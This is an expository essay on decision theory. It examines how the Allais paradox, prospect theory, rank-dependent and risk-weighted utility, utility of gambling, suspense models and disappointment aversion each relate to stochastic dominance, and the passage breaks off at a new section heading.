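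Most people prefer L₁ to L₂, since a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. Most also prefer L₄ to L₃, because L₄ guarantees a million and L₃ leaves a 1% chance of nothing. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. By the sure-thing principle, they should not affect which option a person prefers.

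No utility function fits both preferences. Writing u(5) for the utility of $5 million and so on, a preference for L₁ over L₂ requires

0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

and a preference for L₄ over L₃ requires the same inequality the other way round. Yet neither preference is for a dominated lottery. L₁ has the better chance of $5 million and L₂ the better chance of at least $1 million, and the same is true of L₃ and L₄.

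The pattern is common but not universal. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a version of Allais's menus with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000 that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index, and 53% made the pair of choices that expected utility theory rules out. In a similar study with 98 Stanford students and a football match, 46% did. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 83 experiments that found the Allais paradox "somewhat fragile". Other menus also provide evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) trained a neural network on people's choices from nearly 10,000 menus of lotteries, then searched for menus on which its predictions contradicted the theory. They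 found examples like Allais's and several new kinds. New participants, choosing for real rewards, violated the theory on the new menus about as often as people do on the classic ones.

### Weighting each probability separately

Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, describes why psychologists wanted to change the weights. Expected utility theory explains caution by the shape of the utility function, which seems to describe how much a person likes money. Her attitude to risk seems to belong instead with the way she treats probabilities. The obvious way to represent it is to pass each outcome's probability through a weighting function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If utility is linear in money, a lottery then scores

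w(p₁)x₁ + w(p₂)x₂ + … + w(pₙ)xₙ

Versions of this idea go back at least to a 1948 experiment by Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta.

Suppose w(p) is the square root of p, and compare a sure 100 with an even chance of 100 or 99. The sure 100 dominates the gamble, which can never pay more and may pay less. The sure 100 scores 100. Each prize in the gamble gets a weight of √0.5, or about 0.707, so the gamble scores 70.7 + 70.0 = 140.7 and ranks higher despite being dominated.

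The gamble scores higher because its two weights add up to about 1.41. If we raise the lower prize from 99 to 99.99, the score rises to about 141.4. If we add one more cent, the two prizes become a single prize of 100 with probability 1, and the score drops to 100. Weights that add up to less than 1 can make a gamble score too low. With w(p) = p², an even chance of 100 or 99 scores 49.75 and a sure 99 scores 99, so the agent gives up a free chance of an extra dollar.

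Wakker shows that changing the curve cannot solve the problem. The score avoids such jumps only if w(p + q) always equals w(p) + w(q), and the only nondecreasing weighting function that satisfies this is w(p) = p. With any other function, the total weight on some pair of prizes changes when they merge, and a small enough change in the prizes then produces a dominance violation.

Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 fixes the example, but the theory can still rank a dominated lottery higher. A lottery with a half chance of 100 and otherwise nothing becomes slightly worse if the winning half is split into a quarter chance of 100 and a quarter chance of 99. With rescaled square-root weights, however, the original lottery scores 50 and the split one about 58.3. This happens because, before rescaling, the split gives the winning side two weights of 0.5, which add up to more than its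 original weight of 0.707.

### The editing stage and its cost

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. It values gains and losses instead of final wealth. In most cases it also weights each outcome's probability separately, which can make a lottery score higher than one that dominates it. With square-root weights and linear value, a half chance of 100 scores 70.7, while the split version, with a quarter chance of 100 and a quarter chance of 99, scores 50 + 49.5 = 99.5. The original theory makes an exception for lotteries that guarantee some gain, such as an even chance of 100 or 99, and handles them without violating dominance.

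Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was an editing stage, in which the person simplifies the problem and discards any option that another transparently dominates before scoring the rest. She would notice that the split lottery is a worse version of the half chance and discard it, so its inflated score would never affect her choice.

This works only when she notices the dominance. The formula still ranks the dominated option higher whenever the comparison is hard to see, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of framing is available, so it is unclear when this will happen. This is partly an advantage in describing people, who do sometimes choose dominated lotteries when the dominance is hard to see. But the theory fails as a standard of rational choice, because the agent avoids dominated options only when they are presented in a way that makes the dominance clear.

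Editing also makes her preferences cyclic, even if she never misses a dominated option. If a sure 80 is added to the example, she prefers the split lottery to the sure 80, because 99.5 is more than 80, and the sure 80 to the half chance of 100, because 80 is more than 70.7. But when she compares the half chance with the split lottery, editing removes the split lottery and she takes the half chance. Editing corrects her choice only where one option dominates the other, so her other choices still depend on the faulty scores.

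### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, introduced the first rank-dependent theory of choice under risk. It applies the weighting function to the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better. List the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, and write P(≥ x) for the chance of getting at least x. The rank-dependent utility of the lottery is

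u(x₁) + w(P(≥ x₂))[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(P(≥ xₙ))[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement over it, multiplied by a function of her probability of doing at least that well. The even chance of 100 or 99 guarantees 99 and offers a 0.5 chance of 1 more. If the function is the square root, that 0.5 becomes about 0.707, so the gamble scores 99 + 0.707 × 1, or about 99.7, which is less than 100.

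The same calculation in terms of separate prizes gives the prize of 100 a weight of 0.707 and the prize of 99 the remaining 0.293. The weights always add up to 1, and each prize's weight depends on its rank among the prizes as well as on its probability.

| Lottery | Score with separate weights | Rank-dependent score |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Even chance of 100 or 99 | 140.7 | 99.7 |
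| Half chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Quarter chance of 100, quarter chance of 99, otherwise nothing | 99.5 | 70.5 |

The formula respects dominance because it uses the chances of reaching each level, which also define dominance. If one lottery dominates another, its chance of reaching each level is at least as high, and for some level it is higher. Since w rises with p, it keeps those chances in the same order. Each improvement in the formula has a positive value, so the dominating lottery gets the higher score. This holds whether w bends upwards, downwards or both.

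Respecting dominance requires w to rise everywhere. Wakker considers a "super-pessimistic" agent for whom w(p) is 0 at every probability below 1, so she values a lottery at its worst outcome. She is indifferent between a sure 0 and a half chance of 100, although the second dominates the first. She never strictly prefers a dominated lottery, but her indifference allows her to choose one.

Rank-dependent utility also permits the Allais choices. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let w(p) = p². Then L₁ has a value of 0.02 and L₂ about 0.012, while L₄ has a value of 1 and L₃ about 0.99. An expected-utility agent with the same utilities would choose L₁ and L₃.

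The theory keeps part of the sure-thing principle. Wakker shows that changing an outcome the two options share cannot reverse a preference as long as the outcomes within each option keep their order. Allais's change alters that order. In L₁, tickets 12–100 pay nothing, so ticket 1 ties with them for the worst outcome. In L₃, they pay a million, so ticket 1 is the only losing ticket, and a cautious agent gives it much more weight.

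### Cumulative prospect theory

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman rebuilt prospect theory on this plan, with one weighting function for gains and another for losses. Their example is a die that pays its number in dollars when the number is even and charges it when the number is odd. The $6 gain gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the $4 gain gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the $2 gain gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The loss weights come from w⁻ in the same way, starting with the worst loss, $5. Because the two functions are separate, the six weights need not add up to 1. The theory still respects dominance, because both functions are strictly increasing and all gains and losses are measured from the same zero. Any shift of probability towards better results therefore raises the weighted value of the gains or reduces the weighted size of the losses.

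The new theory keeps the typical pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting moderate and high ones, so it can describe someone who buys lottery tickets and also insures her house. It no longer needs an editing stage to remove dominated options. Respecting dominance helps the theory as a standard of rationality, but it also leaves the theory unable to explain the cases in which people do choose dominated options, and Tversky and Kahneman list this as a drawback.

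### Buchak's case for risk-weighted expected utility

Tversky and Kahneman were describing how people choose, whereas Buchak uses Quiggin's formula in her risk-weighted expected utility theory to set out how people may rationally choose. She calls the weighting function the risk function, r, and allows each agent to have a different one. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives extra weight to worse outcomes, and a concave one gives extra weight to better outcomes. An agent with r(p) = p maximises expected utility, and Buchak counts such an agent as rational too.

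Buchak argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that utilities and probabilities may not settle what an agent should prefer. They specify how much the agent values each outcome and how likely each one is, but the agent must still decide how much a benefit in the better states can make up for a poor result in the worse ones. Buchak compares this to a problem of distributive justice among the agent's possible future selves, in which the agent decides how much weight to give the most fortunate ones. Agents can weight outcomes by their probabilities alone, but Buchak sees no reason why they all must.

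Ahmed's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, gives a simple example of such an agent. She values every dollar equally, has r(p) = p², and can bet a dollar on a fair coin. The bet scores −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. She would accept the bet if the loss were 67 cents smaller, but the win would have to be $2 larger to have the same effect. Expected utility theory can represent her reluctance only by supposing that each extra dollar matters less to her than the last, which by her own account is false.

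The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this supposition has absurd consequences elsewhere. If an expected-utility agent would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, her utility function must flatten so quickly that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Ahmed's agent also refuses the small bet at every level of wealth, but she accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

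This is a good argument that caution about risk and diminishing interest in money are different attitudes. It doesn't show that caution about risk is rational, and Ahmed doubts that it is. He thinks a rational agent must satisfy event-wise dominance, which is Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle limited to finitely many cases. The agent with utilities 0, 1 and 2 breaks this rule. If she learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, L₃ gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores about 1.65, so she prefers it to the sure million from L₄. If she learns that it is one of the others, both options pay a million, so she is indifferent. Yet before she learns anything, she prefers L₄.

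Buchak replies that these two events are too coarse. Ticket 1 pays nothing under L₃ and a million under L₄, so L₃ is not at least as good as L₄ on every ticket. She accepts statewise dominance, which compares lotteries on each individual ticket, but rejects the event-wise version. Ahmed answers that the best reasons for accepting any dominance principle support the event-wise version, which is stronger. If somebody prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it seems obvious that she should also prefer "X if heads, Z if tails" to "Y if heads, Z if tails".

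The disagreement is partly about what counts as an outcome. A preference for the second bet violates stochastic dominance if tickets X and Y are themselves the prizes, but it need not if only the money they might eventually pay counts. In that case, Buchak's agent satisfies dominance as long as r is strictly increasing. Her position therefore depends on applying dominance to final outcomes. This is normal practice, but she relies on it more than an expected-utility theorist does, because expected-utility agents satisfy dominance on either description.

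Other philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew, accept the Allais choices but keep expected utility by describing the outcomes in more detail. The most widely discussed objection to Buchak's theory is that agents who follow it may end up carrying out dominated plans when they make several choices in a row.

### Two different tests

Allais's menus can reveal a departure from expected utility theory but not a dominance violation, since neither menu contains a dominated option. To test for a violation, an experimenter has to offer a dominated lottery alongside the one that dominates it. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, because someone can choose consistently on Allais's menus and still pick a dominated lottery elsewhere.

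Dembo and colleagues measured the two kinds of departure separately in one experiment. In each round, participants divided a budget among three securities, whose prices varied between rounds. Each security paid off in a different one of three equally likely states. Anyone who bought more of a more expensive security than of a cheaper one chose a dominated portfolio, because they could have swapped the two quantities, kept the same chances of each payout, and spent the savings on more of all three securities.

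The experimenters gave each participant three scores. The first measures how closely the participant's choices fit some increasing utility function over portfolios, the second how closely they fit one that also respects dominance, and the third how closely they fit expected utility. Each score has a maximum of 1 and cannot exceed the one before it. A perfectly consistent rank-dependent agent would score 1 on the first two and less than 1 on the third. For most participants, the drop from the second score to the third was small compared with what they had already lost by choosing inconsistently or violating dominance, so rank-dependent theories could explain little of their behaviour.

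## Valuing risk or surprise for its own sake

Rank-dependent theories describe people who are cautious or bold about their chances of reaching each outcome, but not someone who likes the gamble itself, such as a man who gives up a sure $1 for an even chance of $1 or nothing. Economists call a liking or disliking of risk itself, apart from the outcomes, the utility of gambling. A related taste, for surprise, makes a lottery more attractive the harder its result is to predict. Both tastes can lead an agent to choose dominated lotteries. In the main formal model of the utility of gambling, even the slightest taste has this effect. A taste for surprise has it only if it is strong enough relative to the stakes.

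### The utility of gambling

Alfred Marshall complained in his *Principles of Economics* of 1890 that gambling tends to produce "a restless, feverish character". Economists have mentioned the pleasures of gambling ever since, but hardly any have built a theory of them. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, found only three earlier papers that had tried. They think this is because any such theory almost unavoidably violates stochastic dominance or transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern warned in 1944 that a utility of gambling led to contradictions within their framework, and Diecidue and colleagues speculate that the two may have foreseen the problem with dominance.

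The simplest way to represent a taste for gambling is to subtract a penalty for gambling from a lottery's expected utility before comparing it with a sure outcome. For people who enjoy gambling, the penalty is negative. But if the penalty can vary freely with both the lottery and the sure outcome, the theory fits every pattern of choice, including cyclic ones, because one can choose a penalty to match each observed choice. Tversky complained in 1967 that this approach yielded no testable predictions.

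Diecidue and colleagues therefore restrict it. Their agent has two utility functions. She uses v for outcomes that she gets for certain and u for outcomes that she might get from a gamble:

value of a sure outcome x = v(x)

value of a risky lottery = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

She enjoys gambling if u(x) is higher than v(x) and dislikes it if u(x) is lower. Between two risky lotteries, she chooses as an ordinary expected-utility agent would. She uses v only for sure outcomes, and even a one-in-a-million chance of a different prize is enough to switch her to u. Diecidue and colleagues find this psychologically plausible because people see safe and risky options as different in kind, and even a tiny risk can trigger new emotions.

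### Why dominance forces the two utilities together

Take any outcome x, and suppose that some outcome y is better. A lottery that pays y with a small probability p and x otherwise dominates a sure x. An agent who respects dominance must prefer it, so

p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) > v(x)

This has to hold however small p is. As p approaches zero, the left side approaches u(x). If u(x) were less than v(x), the left side would be below v(x) for small enough p, and the agent would prefer the dominated option. So u(x) must be at least v(x).

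Now suppose that some outcome z is worse than x. A sure x dominates a lottery that pays z with a small probability p and x otherwise, so

p·u(z) + (1 − p)·u(x) < v(x)

The left side again approaches u(x) as p shrinks, and this time u(x) cannot be higher than v(x). The two utilities must therefore be equal, so the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with no utility of gambling.

The argument applies only if some outcomes are better than x and some are worse. If x is the best outcome, v(x) may exceed u(x) without affecting her choices, because she would prefer a sure x to any lottery with a chance of something worse even if v(x) equaled u(x). For the same reason, if x is the worst outcome, v(x) may be lower than u(x) without affecting her choices.

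The theorem applies both to people who enjoy gambling and to people who dislike it. Let v(x) = x, and suppose that gambling gives an agent a pleasure of 1, so that u(x) = x + 1. An even chance of $100 or $99.50 is then worth 100.75 to her, so she prefers it to a sure $100. If gambling instead gives her a displeasure of 1, an even chance of $100 or $101 is worth 99.5, so she prefers the sure $100. If the pleasure or displeasure were worth only a cent, the prizes would have to be closer together, but such cases would still exist.

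The result also doesn't depend on how she compares risky lotteries with each other. The proof uses only the facts that better prizes make a lottery more valuable, and that a lottery's value approaches u(x) as the chance of getting x approaches 1. Diecidue and colleagues point out that rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory also have these properties if their weighting functions are strictly increasing and have no jumps at 0 or 1. So a rank-dependent agent who respects dominance will violate it if she adds even a small bonus for gambling.

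Dominance assumes a single ranking of the outcomes, so u and v must put them in the same order. This assumption is natural for amounts of money, but Diecidue and colleagues cite a study of health outcomes by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto in which it failed. When the outcomes were certain, participants preferred death to living with a severe impairment after a stroke. When each outcome had a probability of 0.25, with full recovery otherwise, they preferred risking the impairment to risking death. It is hard to say what dominance would require of these people, because their ranking of the two outcomes depends on whether the outcomes are certain.

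### Betting on odd and even at once

Diecidue and colleagues describe how some casino gamblers bet the same stake X on both odd and even on the same spin of a roulette wheel, which has the numbers 0 to 36. If the ball lands on any number from 1 to 36, one bet wins what the other loses. Zero counts as neither odd nor even, so if it comes up, the gambler loses both stakes. The double bet is therefore a lottery with a 1/37 chance of losing 2X and no chance of a net gain.

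Not betting dominates betting state by state, because no number leaves the gambler with more money than she would have had without the bet. Therefore, no increasing utility function for money can explain the bet.

The model explains it easily. With v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, the double bet is worth

(1/37)(1 − 2X) + (36/37)(1) = 1 − 2X/37

Not betting is worth v(0) = 0, so she bets whenever X is less than $18.50. If she bets $5, she loses 27 cents on average for a pleasure worth a dollar to her, and the casino can sell her the same pleasure again on the next spin.

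The formula's value falls as X rises, so this gambler should always bet the smallest amount the table allows. Her pleasure is worth a dollar whether she stands to lose two cents or $30. This simple version of the model can explain why she gambles at all, but explaining why someone raises the stakes to make the game more exciting requires a theory in which the pleasure depends on the risk.

### A description of behaviour

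Diecidue and colleagues offer their model as a description of what people do, and its main attraction is that it explains a good deal with one small change to expected utility theory. In their version of the Allais choices, the agent has $10,000 in the bank, v is the logarithm of her wealth (set to 0 at her present wealth), and she values any gain 5% less if it comes from a gamble. A 10% chance of $5 million then scores 0.59 and an 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.48, so she chooses the chance of $5 million. If both options also pay $1 million in the other 89% of outcomes, the second becomes a sure $1 million. It scores 4.62 and the first option, still a gamble, scores 4.49, so she now chooses the sure $1 million.

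Her preferences also lead her to make choices that look foolish. She would take a sure $1 million over an even chance of $1.2 million or $1.25 million, which scores only about 4.58, even though either outcome of the gamble would give her more.

Diecidue and colleagues doubt that anybody would knowingly turn down a gamble that always pays more than the sure amount. If the agent's dislike of gambling is a crude rule of thumb, they expect her to notice such an obvious case and take the gamble, while following the model in other choices. Her preferences can then be cyclic. Suppose she values a gamble at its expected payoff minus $1. She prefers a sure $10 to an even chance of $8 or $13, which she values at $9.50, and she prefers that gamble to an even chance of $10.20 or $10.40, which she values at $9.30. But when she compares the last gamble directly with the sure $10, she sees that it always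 pays more and chooses it. Bleichrodt and Schmidt developed a theory of this kind in 2002. It preserves dominance by giving up transitivity, much as the editing stage did in the original version of prospect theory.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that certainty is special. In *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2009) used separate utilities for certain and uncertain outcomes to account for five puzzles about choice, including the uncertainty effect, in which people value a lottery less than its worst prize. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) tested several theories against each other. Expected utility did well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of the subjects. Prospect theory's probability weighting did badly, and a theory based on disappointment aversion did well only if it allowed dominance violations. They found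 that the model with separate utilities for certain and uncertain outcomes was the simplest adequate account. These findings about how people choose give no reason to think that they choose well.

Diecidue and colleagues argue that if rationality requires respecting dominance, their theorem shows that the model cannot be a standard for rational choice. They allow some exceptions. A gamble may require a contract to settle who gets what, while a sure payment requires no paperwork. A person can use a sure gain immediately but may have to wait for a gamble's result, which makes the prize less useful. She may also want to settle her plans, and a small uncertain profit may not be worth the thought.

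In each of these sensible explanations, the gamble comes with a drawback in addition to its prizes, such as a contract or a delay. A sure $100 is better than $100 that requires an afternoon with a lawyer. Diecidue and colleagues therefore write that such a person violates dominance "defined in a narrow sense". The roulette player can point only to her enjoyment of the spin, and it is disputed whether that enjoyment may count as part of the outcome.

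### Suspense as the error of the best forecast

In the model with u and v, a gamble's risk is either present or absent. *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters* (Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory in which the pleasure of uncertainty grows gradually. In this theory, a fictitious forecaster knows which lottery the agent has chosen but not how it will turn out, and announces the forecast with the smallest expected error. Surprise is how far the outcome departs from this forecast, and suspense is the surprise the agent can expect before the outcome is known.

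The agent's utility from a lottery F is her expected utility from the outcomes plus the suspense:

V(F) = E[v(x)] + min E[σ(x, y)]

Here v(x) is again the utility of getting x for certain, y is a forecast, σ(x, y) is the error if the forecast was y and the outcome is x, and the minimum is over all possible forecasts. Corrao and colleagues call the forecaster adversarial because it minimises the errors that the agent enjoys. Because of the minimum, surprises that a better forecast would have prevented add no value for her. A certain outcome is perfectly predictable, so it has no suspense and its value is just v(x).

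In one example, a sports fan's preferred team either wins a match, which is worth 1 to her, or loses, which is worth −1. She chooses, or at least has preferences about, the probability p that her team will win. The error is the squared difference between the result and the forecast, multiplied by a number g that measures how much she enjoys surprise.

The best forecast is the average result, 2p − 1. If the team wins, the squared error is 4(1 − p)², and if it loses, the squared error is 4p². Weighting these by their probabilities gives

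p × 4(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4p² = 4p(1 − p)

so that

V(p) = 2p − 1 + 4gp(1 − p)

The suspense term is zero when the result is certain and largest when p is 0.5. With only two possible results, a higher chance of winning always dominates a lower one, so the fan respects dominance only if V keeps rising from p = 0 to p = 1.

| Chance of winning | No interest in surprise (g = 0) | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
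| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With g = 1, the fan's favourite chance of winning is 75%, which she values at 1.25, compared with 1 for a certain win. She would rather her team had any chance of winning between 50% and 100% than be sure that it will win.

For positive g, violations begin when g exceeds 1/2. The slope of V is 2 + 4g(1 − 2p), which is lowest at p = 1, where it equals 2 − 4g. If g is 1/2 or less, the slope is never negative and a certain win is best. If g is greater than 1/2, V falls as p approaches 1, and the best chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/(4g), which approaches an even match as g grows.

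A fan with g = 0.4 therefore enjoys suspense but never gives up a chance of winning to get it. The theorem about the utility of gambling does not apply to her because its proof relies on a bonus that stays the same size as the risk approaches zero, while hers shrinks with the risk.

### Whether the local utility rises

The match has only two results. For lotteries in general, Corrao and colleagues have a test that uses what they call the local utility. Take a lottery F and its best forecast ŷ(F), and score every possible outcome by its own utility plus the surprise it would cause someone who held that forecast:

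w(x, F) = v(x) + σ(x, ŷ(F))

The agent never strictly prefers a dominated lottery if and only if, for every lottery F, local utility never falls as outcomes improve. This means that the enjoyment of surprise must never outweigh the loss from getting a worse outcome.

To see why this works, suppose that a small amount of probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one. The direct effect on V is the amount of probability moved times the difference in local utility between the two outcomes. The move also changes the best forecast, but that forecast minimizes expected error, so changing it slightly hardly affects the error. The difference in local utility therefore determines whether the agent welcomes the move. A series of such moves can turn any lottery into any other that dominates it, so if the agent objects to none of them, she cannot object to the overall change.

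The test gives the fan's threshold without calculus. When a win is certain, the forecast is 1, so a loss would have a squared error of 4. The local utility of a loss is then −1 + 4g and that of a win is 1, so a loss has higher local utility when g exceeds 1/2.

The test should cover every lottery, including those the agent would not choose if she could pick freely. Suppose the match can also end in a draw, worth 0, and the fan has g = 0.4. If the forecast is a certain win, a draw has a local utility of 0.4 and a loss has one of −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. If her team has a 99% chance of winning, she would therefore rather the remaining 1% be a chance of losing (total value 0.9958) than a chance of drawing (0.9940), although the lottery with the draw dominates the one with the loss. She still likes a certain win best, so if she could fix the result herself, her choice would not reveal the violation. The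 value of g above which she violates dominance depends on which results are possible. It drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when draws are possible, and to 1/4 when every result between −1 and 1 is possible.

An agent with ordinary risk aversion can still violate stochastic dominance. In another of Corrao and colleagues' examples, the agent can choose any lottery over amounts from −1 to 1, and her baseline utility is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is concave. With squared error and g = 2, she chooses a 65% chance of 1 and a 35% chance of −1, even though she could have 1 for certain.

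The theory also allows people to enjoy pleasant surprises more than nasty ones. Corrao and colleagues replace the squared error with λ(eᶻ − z − 1), where z is the outcome minus the forecast and λ is the strength of the taste for surprise. This function rises faster for good surprises than for bad ones. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and v(x) = x, the local utility rises everywhere as long as λ is at most about 1.58. The limit is 1 for a squared error that matches this function for small surprises but treats good and bad ones alike. Agents who mostly like good news can thus have a stronger taste for surprise without choosing dominated lotteries.

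### Deliberate mistakes

Because suspense depends on squared errors, doubling the prizes quadruples the suspense but only doubles the average payoff. An agent who respects dominance when the prizes are small may therefore violate it when they are large.

Corrao and colleagues apply this to a bettor who wins b if she backs the right contestant and nothing otherwise. Suppose she can find out for free who will win. If gb is 1 or less, she always picks the winner. If gb is greater than 1, she deliberately picks the loser some of the time, and her chance of being right is 1/2 + 1/(2gb). For example, if g is 0.1 per dollar, she is always right when the prize is $10, but right only 60% of the time when it is $50.

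This prediction depends heavily on the choice of squared error. Another of their examples measures suspense by half the average gap between two independent draws from the lottery. This measure doubles when the prizes double, so raising the stakes would not make the bettor less accurate. The formula alone therefore doesn't show that people who like surprise get careless when a lot of money is involved.

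In another example, the agent can always add $1 to her payoff by choosing the better of two actions, and luck adds another $1 half the time. If she always takes the better action, she ends up with $1 or $2. With g = 1 and free information about her luck, she takes the better action only when she is lucky, giving up a dollar when she is unlucky to widen the gap between her payoffs. She then ends up with $2 or nothing. This lowers her average payoff from $1.50 to $1 but raises the variance from 0.25 to 1, so her total value rises from 1.75 to 2. If g is greater than 1, she will even pay for some information about her luck, which would be useless to an agent who cared only about money.

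Corrao and colleagues observe that their agents need not respect dominance, because a risky and exciting option may appeal more than a sure thing that dominates it. They study what these agents do, but do not say whether such preferences are rational. They have in mind people such as traders and sports bettors, who may value the suspense as well as the expected return. The fan who prefers a 75% chance of winning can likewise admit that a certain win offers better results, but say that she wants to watch a contest.

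### Disliking surprise

Some people hate suspense, and they can violate dominance too. The forecaster model does not cover them, because it requires that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries should never object to tossing a coin to decide between them. But making g negative in the formula for the match gives a simple picture of a fan who dislikes surprise. With g = −1,

V(p) = 2p − 1 − 4p(1 − p)

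A certain loss is worth −1. A 10% chance of winning is worth −0.8 − 0.36 = −1.16, so she would rather know that her team will lose than have that chance. A supporter who says she can stand defeat but not hope may have preferences like these. At g = −1, she prefers a certain loss to any chance of winning below 50% and is indifferent at exactly 50%.

The slope of V is now lowest at p = 0, where it equals 2 + 4g, so violations begin when g falls below −1/2. If a loss is certain, a win would come as a shock, and the agent would dislike the shock more than it would value the win. Violations therefore occur near a certain win for agents with a strong taste for surprise, and near a certain loss for those with a strong distaste for it.

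With squared error, suspense is g times the variance of the lottery. The fan who dislikes surprise therefore has the same preferences as an investor who ranks portfolios by their average return minus a penalty for variance. This rule is common in finance, but it can violate dominance however small the penalty is, if the prizes can be large enough.

Suppose an investor values a gamble at its average payoff minus 0.002 times its variance, with payoffs measured in dollars. She would pay 20 cents to avoid betting $10 on a fair coin, so she is not extremely cautious. A free ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 has an average payoff of $10 and a variance of 9,900, so she values it at 10 − 19.80 = −9.80. She would pay up to $9.80 not to have the ticket, even though it cannot lose her money. The unlikely gain lowers the ticket's value because it is so far from the average that it makes the variance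 large.

Financial economists can avoid this problem by assuming that returns follow normal distributions. One normal distribution dominates another only if it has a higher average and the same variance, and an investor who uses the rule always prefers the dominant one. The problem reappears with lottery tickets, options and other assets whose returns are far from normal.

### Fear of disappointment

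Kőszegi and Rabin studied a more psychological kind of aversion to surprise in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*. They measure gains and losses from what a person recently expected to get, which may be several outcomes with different probabilities, whereas prospect theory usually measures them from what she already has. Their theory predicts, as prospect theory does, that she will dislike insuring against losses if the risk takes her by surprise. But if she anticipates both the risk and the chance to insure, it predicts that she will be averse even to small risks.

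In one version of the theory, the lottery she chooses sets her expectations. She compares the outcome she gets with each outcome the same lottery might have given her. She feels a gain of ηd if she does better by d, and a loss of ηλd if she does worse by d. Here η is the weight she gives these comparisons, and λ, which is greater than 1, is how many times more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases.

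In the match, the two results differ by 2. She wins when she might have lost with weight p(1 − p), and loses when she might have won with the same weight. The total value is therefore

V(p) = 2p − 1 − 2η(λ − 1)p(1 − p)

With η = 1 and λ = 3, this is the formula for the fan with g = −1, so she too prefers a certain loss to a 10% chance of winning. These numbers are not extreme, since losses weigh only twice as much as gains once we include the value of the dollar itself. Losing a dollar she had counted on lowers her utility by 1 + 3 = 4, and gaining an unexpected dollar raises it by 1 + 1 = 2. She respects dominance only if η(λ − 1) is at most 1.

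Although the formulas agree for the match, the penalty for disappointment in this theory grows in proportion to the stakes, while a penalty on variance grows with their square. If η(λ − 1) is at most 1 and the agent's utility from money itself is linear, she respects dominance whatever the size of the prizes. The investor with a fixed penalty on variance violates it when the prizes are large enough.

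This version is also related to rank-dependent utility. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, proved that when gains and losses enter linearly, as they do here, the preferences that respect dominance are exactly those that belong both to rank-dependent utility and to another generalisation of expected utility, quadratic utility. For our agent, the corresponding weighting function is

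w(p) = p − η(λ − 1)p(1 − p)

which rises everywhere only if η(λ − 1) is at most 1. At that limit, the formula becomes w(p) = p². The cautious agent in Ahmed's review of Buchak uses the same function, so an agent with η = 1 and λ = 2 would agree with her about every gamble for money. One of them dreads disappointment and the other gives extra weight to the worse outcomes as a matter of policy, but nobody could tell them apart from their choices between such gambles. With a little more loss aversion, the first would begin to choose dominated lotteries.

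### Surprise that arrives in stages

*A decision-making model with anticipation of surprise for explaining 'irrational' economic behaviors* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2021) also starts from the difference between an outcome and its expected value. In the model, good surprises attract people and bad ones repel them, large surprises count disproportionately, and bad surprises count more than good ones. As a result, people dislike most gambles but like long shots. The paper compares only options with equal or nearly equal expected values. If the expected values are exactly equal, neither option can dominate the other, because a dominating lottery always has a higher expected value. A later paper, *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025), extends the idea to options with different expected values. Good anticipated surprise raises an option's utility above its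 expected value and bad anticipated surprise lowers it, so a strong enough adjustment could favour a dominated lottery.

Chan and Toyoizumi's discussion of blackjack contains what may be a real case. A player whose cards total 16, facing a dealer who shows 10, can take another card or stand. They report that experienced gamblers overwhelmingly stand, although this is slightly the worse choice. On their description of the game, both choices end in winning or losing the same stake. If so, a lower expected return must mean a lower chance of winning, and standing is stochastically dominated. (They treat the two expected returns as equal, since the difference is small.)

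Their explanation relies on the order of events. A player who takes a card immediately learns something about her prospects, then learns the final result after the dealer plays. If she stands, she gets no such early news from her own hand. The two options can therefore involve different surprises along the way, even if the final results and their probabilities are the same.

Corrao and colleagues find that how much people want to know in advance depends on when they value suspense. An agent who mostly values suspense at the end prefers to learn nothing beforehand, like people who avoid hearing the score of a match they plan to watch later. One who mostly values early suspense prefers to learn the whole result at the first opportunity. If either would give up even a cent for her preferred timing, she chooses a dominated monetary lottery.

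## Choosing a dominated option in order to learn

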